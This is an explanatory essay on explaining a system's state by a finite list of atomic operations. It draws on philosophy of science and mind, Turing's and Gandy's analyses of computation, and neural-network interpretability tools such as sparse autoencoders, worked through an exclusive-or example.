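# Explaining a system's state by a finite list of atomic operations

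## What it means to explain a state by a finite list of operations

Explanation by decomposition accounts for what a system does by naming its parts or operations and describing how they combine. For example, a physiologist explains the circulation of the blood by describing the chambers and valves of the heart, and an engineer explains why a calculator shows 12 after someone enters 7 + 5 by listing the logical steps that its circuits carried out. Philosophers of science call such explanations constitutive because they describe what the behaviour consists of while it is happening, whereas a causal history describes the earlier events that led to it.

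A system's state is the set of values that all its variables have at one moment, such as the voltages in the calculator just before the 12 appears. To explain the state by a list of operations is to give operations, and an order for them, that produce those values from the input. Someone can then ask how each operation is carried out. If one step is "add the two digits", the explanation of how the machine adds will involve logic gates, which are small circuits that combine yes-or-no signals, and the explanation of how a gate works will involve transistors. The series of explanations may end in operations that need no explanation, it may go on for ever, or people may stop it for some other reason, such as having learned what they wanted to know.

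An atomic operation, or primitive, of an explanation is one that the explanation uses without breaking it down. The level at which the explanation stops breaking things down is its stopping point. What makes a stopping point good is a philosophical question, but it is also a practical one for researchers who study neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. They try to break the networks' internal states into units and have to decide when they have reached the right ones.

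### Three senses of "atomic"

"Atomic" can mean having no parts. Philosophers call a thing with no parts a mereological atom, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes.

"Atomic" may also mean only that the method in use does not divide the operation further. Someone adding long numbers on paper breaks the sum into columns and each column into additions of single digits. They stop there because they know from memory that 7 + 5 is 12, though a calculator computes the same sum in many smaller steps.

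In a third use, an atomic thing is one that needs no further explanation. Philosophers usually call such a thing "fundamental", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fundamentality* records one definition on which a fact is fundamental if and only if no other fact explains it. According to the encyclopedia's *Fundamentality* (2018), the most influential definitions are based on independence instead. On these definitions, a fundamental thing depends on nothing else for its existence, or has no ground, where a fact's ground is whatever it holds in virtue of.

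Having no parts is different from needing no explanation. *Atomism and Fundamentality* (Schnieder, 2020) distinguishes two claims: that the part-whole structure of reality has minimal elements, and that its grounding structure does. The philosopher Bernard Bolzano defended both, but a person can hold either one alone. Jonathan Schaffer, a contemporary metaphysician, argues that parts depend on their wholes, so the one fundamental thing is the cosmos, which has everything else as a part. Conversely, even if a particle has no parts, we can still ask why it is where it is.

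These distinctions limit what an experiment can establish. If a method fails to split a unit, the unit is atomic for that method. A researcher needs a further argument to conclude that the unit has no parts, since a finer method might find some, and a different argument to conclude that nothing explains it.

### Three kinds of regress

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines a regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to or generates the next. The calculator gives rise to three such series, each about something different.

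One chain of explanation goes from a whole to its parts. An addition consists of gate operations, those consist of events in transistors, and so on. The chain would never end if matter were what metaphysicians call gunk, stuff whose every part has further parts. Classical mereology does not rule this out, because it guarantees a largest thing that contains all others but does not guarantee smallest things.

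Another series of explanations runs back through causes. The calculator adds as it does because a factory built it to a certain design. The design exists because an engineer drew it up, and earlier events led the engineer to do so. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, and nothing precedes itself, this series cannot end or loop. Evidence from physics bears on this series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Big Bang as a reason to think that past time is finite, and this evidence has no direct counterpart for the series that runs through parts.

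The remaining series consists of justifications. An engineer who believes the list of operations is correct has reasons, perhaps voltmeter readings, and those reasons need support in turn, such as a check that the voltmeter works. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used this series to question whether any belief has adequate support.

An answer in one series does not settle the others. A full account of how the calculator came to be built may not explain how it works now, and a correct list of its operations may rest on poor evidence. Explanation by decomposition mainly concerns the series into parts, but the series of justifications also matters whenever two researchers propose different lists and each list is supported by tests.

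Philosophers have three general responses to any such series. Foundationalists hold that it ends in members that do not get their standing from a further member. Coherentists let the explanation run in a circle, or let the members support one another in a web. Infinitists accept that the series never ends. Foundationalism is the default, and many writers dismiss infinitism without discussion because they consider an endless regress vicious, meaning that it prevents the first question from ever being answered. Whether an endless regress does prevent this depends a good deal on what the first question was.

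### Networks, neurons and features

Neural networks suit this subject because a researcher can read every variable and set it to any value, and knows the complete list of arithmetic operations from the start. Yet few researchers would accept that list as an explanation of what a network is doing.

The basic component is the unit, or neuron. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

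z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and then a = f(z).

The result a is the unit's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed across inputs. The activations change with each input, and together they make up the network's state on that input.

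Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), with one function per layer. Language models also contain other components, especially attention, which carries information between positions in a text. But for a given input, they also perform a finite number of additions, multiplications and similar steps.

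Finding out what each neuron responds to often fails to explain this arithmetic, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

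The leading explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties of the input than it has neurons, and it may do this by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own fixed proportions of activation across many neurons. For example, two neurons span a plane, which can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. As long as only one of the three properties is present at a time, the activations show which one it is, although neither neuron is dedicated to a single property. Hundreds of neurons allow very many directions that are nearly at right angles, and interference is rare between properties that seldom occur together.

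In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues themselves describe how a polysemantic neuron can arise without superposition. In their example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and it receives four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different word.

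- If the neuron comes on for A alone, the network predicts the word after A perfectly and has to guess among three words otherwise. Its average error, in the usual logarithmic measure, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If it comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7.

Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B.

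A feature is a property that researchers think a network represents, and they often take it to correspond to a direction in the network's activations. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should both predict the presence of some concept and causally affect what the model does. Researchers can test the causal part with an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and looking at what changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes or weakens a part, for example by setting a neuron to zero or subtracting a direction from the activations. If the model talks less about the colour blue when a researcher removes the supposed "blue" direction, that is evidence that the model was using it.

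### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, someone has to find the directions. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool for this. It is a second, small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first, and it works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x, the list of activations in one layer, and computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary:

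fᵢ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up the dictionary's directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The matrix W, the vectors b and c, and the directions are all things the autoencoder learns. Training makes the following sum as small as it can, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|).

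The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term, on the right, penalizes every strength above zero, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long, with no gain in sparsity.

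Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The term is worth keeping separate from "feature", though many papers use that word for the entries too. The training sum rewards accurate reconstruction with few entries, but it has no term for what the first network later does with its activations. A latent may therefore match something the network uses, or it may only be a convenient way of rewriting the numbers, so researchers have had to devise separate tests to tell which. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features, though they found it suggestive that similar features appeared in different models.

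### Finite lists and short lists

Every computation that a digital machine completes is a finite list of operations, so a finite explanation is no achievement. Such a list can be far too long for anyone to read, and a person who wants to understand something usually needs a short one.

A short description of a state can depend on a dictionary much larger than the state itself. Bricken and colleagues used autoencoders to rewrite the activations of 512 neurons, a state of 512 numbers, with dictionaries of various sizes, the largest with 131,072 directions. Suppose ten latents of that dictionary are active on some input. Since 131,072 is 2 to the power 17, it takes 17 bits to identify each latent and 170 bits to identify all ten, plus the bits needed to give their strengths. This description is short, but it can't be understood without the dictionary, which has 512 numbers for each direction,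 or about 67 million in all.

An explanation's description length is the total number of bits needed to write it down, including its definitions. A researcher who describes thousands of states with one dictionary can spread the bits used for definitions over all of them, so a long dictionary is not necessarily wasteful. Still, saying that a dictionary lists all the parts there are is a much larger claim than saying that one state is the sum of ten parts.

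### One small network with two lists of parts

Exclusive-or is the function of two yes-or-no inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two layers can. Jurafsky and Martin present a network, taken from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, with two neurons in the middle layer:

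h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Their output unit applies ReLU once more, which changes nothing, because y never falls below zero. There are four possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So the middle layer has only three possible states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the table fully describes the network's behaviour. What are the parts of the state (2, 1)?

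One answer explains the network neuron by neuron. The neuron h₁ holds the count of ones in the input. The neuron h₂ holds the carry, as in written addition. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so when the count reaches two, a 1 moves to the next column. On this reading, the network adds two binary digits and outputs the last digit of the sum, which is the count minus twice the carry.

The other answer describes the middle layer's state as a weighted sum of two directions. Let OR be 1 when at least one input is 1, and AND be 1 when both are. The state is then always OR times (1, 0) plus AND times (1, 1). The output weights, 1 and −2, turn (1, 0) into 1 and (1, 1) into 1 − 2 = −1, so y = OR − AND. On this reading, the network computes whether any input is on and cancels the result if both are.

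| State (h₁, h₂) | Count and carry | OR and AND |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) | 0 × (1, 0) + 0 × (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) | 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the lists of parts differ. The items on each list can be defined in terms of the other. For example, the count is OR plus AND, and OR is the count minus the carry. Whichever list a person starts from, at least one item on the other list is compound.

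Count and carry have the advantage of being the outputs of actual neurons, whereas OR in this network is the difference between two neurons' outputs. No single ReLU unit can compute OR, whatever its weights, as *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) states in a lemma. For two inputs, the unit must give 0 on (0, 0), so its bias b is at most zero. It must give 1 when either input is on alone, so each weight is 1 − b. With both inputs on, the sum is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but OR requires 1. A single ReLU unit can compute AND, as h₂ does here. Needing more than one ReLU unit counts against OR only for someone who has already chosen ReLU units as the elementary operations. The older threshold unit, which gives 1 whenever its sum is positive, computes OR in one step. Someone who wants parts that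 are either present or absent will prefer OR and AND, since the count takes three values.

Interventions do not show which reading is correct either. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and a researcher removes the part of the state that registers that both inputs are on. On the first reading, that part is the carry, so the researcher sets h₂ to zero, which changes the state to (2, 0) and the output to 2. On the second reading, it is AND, so the researcher subtracts (1, 1), which changes the state to (1, 0) and the output to 1. Each reading correctly predicts the result of its own ablation, but the readings differ on which ablation removes only one part.

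A sparse autoencoder would not pick either count and carry or OR and AND. If it has no bias terms, its directions all have length one, and it must reconstruct each state exactly, the sparsity penalty for the state (2, 1) is 3 with count and carry and about 2.41 with OR and AND. The penalty is lower still, about 2.24, with a third dictionary that has one latent along (1, 0) for "exactly one input is on" and another along (2, 1) for "both are on". All three dictionaries have the same penalty for the other states. The third is therefore the sparsest, but it is the poorest explanation because its first latent is exclusive-or itself.

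Larger networks have many more readings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then searched all its subnetworks and found 85 that computed it perfectly on their own. In each of these, they labelled every neuron as a logic gate by cutting its range of activations into a part that means 0 and a part that means 1. They kept a labelling only if the gates agreed with one another all the way to the output. In the small network above, a cut between 0 and 1 makes h₁ an OR gate and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate, but the second labelling fails because h₁ and h₂ would both be 0 for (0, 0) and for (0, 1), where the outputs differ. The 85 subnetworks still had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each. That number depends on how permissive the test is as well as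 on how the network works.

Training can also produce different networks for the same task. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines 296 trained networks with two ReLU neurons each and identifies six qualitatively distinct solutions to exclusive-or. These solutions differ in their weights and in the values in their middle layers, whereas "count and carry" and "OR and AND" are two descriptions of a single network with one set of weights.

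One could say that the difference doesn't matter because the two lists are one explanation in two notations, like a length in feet and in metres. One could also say that at most one of them gives the parts the network really has, or that the question has no answer until someone says what the explanation is for. Such reactions draw on five views about where explanation by decomposition may stop.

- Explanation ends in elementary operations, which have no simpler operations inside them and from which everything else in the system follows.
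- Explanation ends where an investigation stops asking, so that one and the same step can be primitive for one inquiry and compound for another.
- Explanation ends where further detail makes no difference to the behaviour in question, whatever smaller parts there may be.
- Explanation needs no last level, because each level can account for the one above it even if the series never ends.
- Some systems have no useful list of parts, because what they do depends on the whole in a way that no division into separate operations captures.

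## The view that explanation ends in elementary operations

The case for elementary operations rests mainly on two arguments. The first, from the theory of computation, starts with an analysis of how people calculate with pencil and paper. The second, from the philosophy of mind, is that nobody could act intelligently if every operation needed another operation to guide it.

### Turing's analysis of a human computer

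In the 1930s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) asked what processes such a person can carry out when computing a number. He wanted to show that a simple kind of machine could compute every number that a person can compute by rule, so he had to work out what a person's calculation consists of.

Turing supposed that the person writes on a strip of paper divided into squares, since calculation never really needs the second dimension of the page. He argued that there can be only finitely many symbols. A symbol is a pattern of ink in a square, and he measured the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. If there were infinitely many symbols, some would be arbitrarily close together, and the person would mix them up. The restriction matters little, because a string of symbols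 can stand in for an extra symbol. For example, ten digits are enough to write every whole number.

Turing argued that a person's states of mind must be finite in number, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He also assumed a limit, B, on how many squares a person can take in at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of nines has fifteen digits or sixteen.

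He then split the work into "simple operations", steps so basic that "it is not easy to imagine them further divided". Each operation makes one of the following changes and may also change the person's state of mind.

- It changes the symbol on one square that the person is observing.
- It moves the person's attention from an observed square to another one, at most L squares away, where L is a fixed number.

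The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next operation. With m states of mind, k possible symbols and B symbols in view at once, there are at most m × kᴮ combinations, so a finite table can list the next operation for each.

Take a person who adds 1 to the binary number 1011, which is eleven, and who looks at one square at a time. Three states of mind are enough, "carry", "move" and "done", with four rules:

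- In "carry", looking at a 1: write 0 and switch to "move".
- In "carry", looking at a 0: write 1 and switch to "done".
- In "carry", looking at a blank square: write 1 and switch to "done".
- In "move": look at the next square to the left and switch to "carry".

The person starts at the right-hand end.

| Operations so far | Paper | Observed square | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | last | carry |
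| 1 | 1010 | last | move |
| 2 | 1010 | third | carry |
| 3 | 1000 | third | move |
| 4 | 1000 | second | carry |
| 5 | 1100 | second | done |

The result is 1100, or twelve. Each row gives the complete state of the system, and the starting state and five operations together account for the final state.

The phrase "state of mind" might seem to cover any amount of thinking. Turing therefore imagined a person who does one step at a sitting, then leaves, forgets everything, and relies on a written note to resume. The note, which replaces the state of mind, must contain instructions for doing one step and writing the next note. Together, the note and the paper form a single line of symbols, and a fixed rule determines each line from the one before.

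Turing admitted that arguments of this kind are appeals to intuition, but his analysis does contain a test. An operation is simple only if there is a fixed limit on how much it has to deal with. He imagines a mathematical paper so long that it includes a Theorem 157767733443477. A reader can recognise Theorem 12 at a glance, but recognising this one is a compound operation, because the reader would have to compare long numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

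An operation that passes this test may still have parts. Writing a 1 takes a movement of the hand, and Turing's measure of distance treats a symbol as many points of ink. The list of operations that explains a particular calculation also depends on the limits B and L, since someone who can take in several squares at once may finish in fewer steps. The limits do not affect which numbers people can compute, however, because according to Turing, a machine of his basic kind can compute any sequence that a machine with larger limits can.

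### Gandy's extension to machines

Unlike people, machines can change several symbols at once. In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a square grid is on or off, and all the cells update at once. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of the eight cells around it. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, extended the analysis to such cases in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). Sieg and Byrnes (1999) explain in *An abstract model for parallel computations* that Turing based his restrictions on the limits of human memory, whereas Gandy appealed to physics.

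Gandy laid down four principles for machines that work in separate steps and without chance. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, put them informally, and in plainer words still they come to this:

- The machine has a set of possible states and a rule that leads from each state to the next.
- A state may have parts that have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit on how complex this hierarchy can be.
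- The basic parts are of limited size and come in a limited number of types, and every state is an assembly of them.
- Each part of the next state depends only on a limited region of the present one.

Gandy based the principle about regions on the physical assumptions that basic parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so in a step of that length nothing farther away can affect a part, and only a limited number of basic parts fit within that distance.

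He then proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device satisfying all four principles can. So even if such a device changes a million cells at once, a clerk changing one symbol at a time could compute the same results, given enough time.

This is a strong result about computation, but it supports absolute stopping points less than it seems to. Gandy assumed that the hierarchy of parts has a limit, and the theorem shows what follows if it does. The principles also exclude some conceivable machines. Gandy did not count analogue devices, which use continuously varying quantities, as "mechanical". He regretted that the principle about regions fails in Newton's physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed.

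Copeland and Shagrir discuss a machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step took one unit of time, the machine would complete infinitely many steps in two units. It could determine whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do. Each of its steps would still be one of Turing's elementary steps, but no finite list of them would describe its work. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak conclude that Gandy's thesis about machines is an open empirical hypothesis.

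Kurt Gödel objected to the analysis of people as well. He thought the mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinct states might grow without limit. In *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, Israel (2002) treats Gödel and Gandy as raising, in very different ways, the possibility that some procedures do not reduce to Turing's steps.

### Rules that need other rules

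The best-known regress argument about intelligent action is in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle concluded that people can sometimes act intelligently without first thinking about how to act. Suppose they never could. A chess player who makes a good move would first have to consider a rule, such as "protect the king". Thinking of that rule at the right moment, out of the many she knows, also takes intelligence, so she would first have to think about which rule to consider, and before that about how to think about it. Every intelligent act would have to wait for another, and nobody could ever begin.

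Ryle considered such an infinite series of acts logically impossible. A critic could answer that the series would fit into a short time if each act took half as long as the one after it. The argument is safer if each act has a minimum duration. If each act of thought takes at least a millisecond, at most a thousand successive acts can fit into the second before a move. Gandy's physical assumptions provide such a minimum, because even light needs some time to cross a part of a given size.

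Lewis Carroll had found a similar regress in logic. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise refuses the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still refuses Z, so Achilles asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He can go on adding premises forever. Without a rule of inference, any number of premises yields only the premises themselves. At some point the Tortoise has to do something, namely draw the conclusion. In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch took the moral of the dialogue to be that learning to infer is learning to do something, not merely learning more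 facts about logic.

The same reply works against Ryle's regress. A person or machine need not consult anything to carry out an operation. A calculator's program may include the instruction "add", which the machine has to fetch from memory, but the adding circuit contains no instructions for adding. When its input voltages change, its output voltages change to give the sum.

Any system that follows rules must therefore do some things without following rules. This is the most secure part of the case for elementary operations, but it doesn't establish which operations those are, or even that they are simple. An engineer can build a circuit that multiplies directly or one that only adds, and both work without following rules.

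### Fodor's little man and Dennett's homunculi

Philosophers of mind turned this reply into a method for explaining intelligence. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagined a little man in the head who keeps a library. When the person wants to tie their shoes, the little man takes down a book of instructions. He reads the instruction to take one end of the lace in the left hand and pushes a button marked with those words. The button sets wheels, cogs and levers in motion, and the hand grasps the lace. Stich and Nichols call this paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that guides a person without their awareness.

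Fodor defended the form of explanation behind this story, though the story itself is a caricature. He argued that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man only stands in for abilities psychologists cannot yet describe. Psychologists can replace him gradually. Fodor suggested that grasping the lace might turn out to need its own foreman, with workers under him who look for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. A finished theory would analyse every psychological process it mentioned into elementary instructions, meaning ones the nervous system carries out without following any others.

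Fodor also used a version of Ryle's regress to limit what needs instructions. If speaking Latin well had its own instructions, separate from those for speaking Latin, doing *that* well would need another set, and so on forever. Fodor concluded that someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as someone who speaks it badly, only better.

Critics of such theories raise the homunculus objection, named after the Latin for "little man". If a person sees and understands because a little man inside does, that little man seems to need another inside him. Daniel Dennett answered this objection in *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among homunculi that evaluate, remember, oversee and so on. The programmer then divides each of these into smaller, less clever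 ones. The process ends with adders and subtractors that need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, so a machine can replace them.

To multiply six by eight, for example, a computer can set a running total to 0 and a counter to 8. It then checks whether the counter is at zero and, if it isn't, subtracts one from the counter, adds six to the total and checks again. After the counter and total are set, this takes nine checks, eight subtractions and eight additions, and none of these 25 operations is a multiplication. Addition can be broken down too. For two binary digits, an exclusive-or gate gives the last digit of the sum and an AND gate gives the carry, and neither gate adds. A person who didn't know what multiplication was could learn it from this account, but not from being told that the computer has a little multiplier inside it.

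### Whether each level must be simpler

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three requirements in this tradition. The abilities of the parts must differ from the ability of the whole and be simpler, and the division must continue until no part has any mental ability. William Lycan, for instance, described a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. Figdor argues that scientists don't follow these requirements. For example, planets and the nuclei of their atoms both rotate, and a piano string vibrates in part because its molecules vibrate, which nobody considers an empty explanation.

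Figdor's psychological examples include a model of learning that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1981, in which a system learns to predict what is coming. They meant it to apply to whole animals but suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons, and in 2001 Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate patterns of neural activity. If both an animal and some of its parts predict, then at least one good explanation of a mental ability attributes the same ability to the parts. Dennett replies to such cases that the parts have only a partial or "quasi" version of the ability. Figdor objects that if a defender can always say this, the requirement is impossible to refute.

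Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, distinguishes explaining why a system is in a state from explaining what that state is. This distinction settles much of the dispute. If surgeons found a clever little man in someone's head, looking at images from the retina, the discovery could explain why that person now sees the page in front of them, but not what seeing is, since the same question would arise about the little man. Similarly, the motion of atoms may help explain why a planet revolves, but explaining what revolving is requires the laws of motion, which cover planets and atoms alike.

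So the parts must lack an ability only if dividing the whole into parts is meant to explain what that ability is. Figdor thinks that equations can explain this in psychology, as they do for rotation. One of her examples is the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It represents a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. If she is right, we can explain what deciding is without first finding parts that do not decide. This weakens the case for elementary operations, because the argument that the series of divisions must end relied on the parts becoming less clever at each step.

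Even in computers, a lower level need not be simpler than the one above. An engineer could replace each AND gate in an adder with a whole computer programmed to behave like an AND gate. Though inefficient, the adder would still work, and each computer inside it could do far more than the adder itself.

### Whether the last level is free of meaning

Dennett's method reduces the intelligence of the parts faster than it reduces their meaning. The states of the multiplier stand for numbers, and so do the states of the much simpler adder. A gate's inputs stand for the binary digits 0 and 1 instead, but something still has to give them that meaning.

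Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that the homunculus remains because physics describes voltages, and a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only if someone treats it as one. The user of an ordinary computer interprets the voltages this way, but nobody does so for the brain. Dividing the operations further cannot remove the need for an interpreter, because the interpreter is outside the operations at every level.

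A single gate illustrates Searle's idea. Suppose it outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 4 volts is 1 and 7 volts is 0 | If 4 volts is 0 and 7 volts is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

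Under one convention this is an AND gate, and under the other it is an OR gate. Nothing in the circuit favours either.

Searle goes further and suggests that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program. This is too strong, because a gate has to give the right output for every possible input, including inputs it never receives. The circuit above can be an AND gate or an OR gate, but no consistent way of labelling its voltages makes it an exclusive-or gate. Exclusive-or gives each output for two of the four inputs, while this circuit gives one output for one input and the other output for three. Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably rule out the wall, but maintains that someone still has to assign the labels.

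The gate example supports him on that narrower point. Someone can describe the last level purely in volts without interpreting anything, but that description doesn't mention AND, addition or numbers. To explain how the machine multiplies, they must also say which voltages stand for which digits. So the elementary operations can work without intelligence, but a list of them explains a calculation only if it comes with an interpretation.

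### Whether the stop is absolute

Fodor's elementary instructions are elementary for psychology. The little man's work ends when he pushes the button, but a mechanic would want to explain the wheels and cogs behind it. Someone could accept everything Fodor says and still hold that explanations stop at different places in different fields.

Dennett later decided that he had stopped his explanation "at least one step too early". In 1978 he had pictured the brain's smallest agents as obedient clerks. By 2008 he thought that neurons, unlike the parts of a computer, compete for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks. He still believed that a machine could replace a single neuron, so he had not given up the claim that explanation eventually reaches parts with no intelligence. But he now thought that the behaviour of a neuron also needed explaining.

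The arguments of Ryle, Fodor and Dennett therefore support only the conclusion that explanations appealing to rules or intelligence must reach operations that involve neither. They do not show that those operations have no parts, or that nothing explains them.

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky (2012) presents a more ambitious version of the view, which he calls the Great Reductionist Thesis. According to this thesis, people will eventually be able to express every meaningful statement in terms of physical facts and logic. He considers the statement that the numbers of apples in two piles on a table, one of two and one of three, multiply to six. It is true because of a physical fact about the table and a logical operation on that fact. The physical fact alone isn't enough, since the table holds only five apples and no group of six. Pure mathematics isn't enough either, since the statement would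 become false if someone took an apple away.

Yudkowsky applies this to statements about what would have happened. No arrangement of particles in the actual world is the world in which Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy. On Yudkowsky's account, a person who says that nobody else would have shot Kennedy is performing a logical operation, an intervention, on a model of the actual causes. The person cuts one event off from its causes, sets it to a different value and works out the consequences.

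The thesis includes two kinds of ingredient but no list of elementary operations, so it could be true even if matter had no smallest parts. Yudkowsky presents it as a project and admits that his own picture still contains something he has not reduced, which he uses to make sense of probabilities in quantum mechanics. When readers asked why there should be exactly two kinds of ingredient, he replied that these two are "crisp" and the proposals for a third are not. He also thought one of the two might eventually reduce to the other. One reader doubted that anyone could reduce logic to anything else, since doing so would require logic.

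## The view that explanation ends where an investigation stops asking

Biologists often end an explanation at parts that a chemist or physicist could break down further, and few people think this makes the explanation worse. Philosophers known as the new mechanists have built an account of explanation on this practice. They hold that where an explanation should stop depends on the purpose of the investigation.

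### Mechanisms and bottoming out

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or pushing. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, a complete description names the activity behind each step. If nobody can name one of those activities, the explanation has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) records a looser definition that many philosophers now prefer, which leaves out "regular" because some mechanisms work only once.

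The main example in *Thinking about Mechanisms* is how one nerve cell signals to another. An electrical signal reaches the end of the first cell, which releases molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage.

The electrical signal has a mechanism of its own. At rest, the fluid inside a nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. When certain channels in the cell membrane open, positively charged sodium ions flow in, and the inside rises to a peak of about 50 millivolts positive. Biologists call this change depolarization.

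The opening of a channel is also a mechanism. The channel is a protein with a corkscrew-shaped stretch that has positive charges spaced evenly along it. As depolarization spreads along the cell, it repels these charges. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore through the membrane, and hairpin-shaped pieces of the protein move into the pore. Their charges make the channel selective for sodium ions, which move through the pore by diffusion and electrical attraction.

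The explanation stops here, although someone could still ask why like charges repel, or what quantum mechanics implies about the chemical bonds in the corkscrew. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out. The lowest parts and activities are those "accepted as relatively fundamental or taken to be unproblematic" for the purposes of a scientist, a research group or a field. Molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions that turn, bond, repel or diffuse. A neurobiologist who studies whole-animal behaviour may stop several levels higher.

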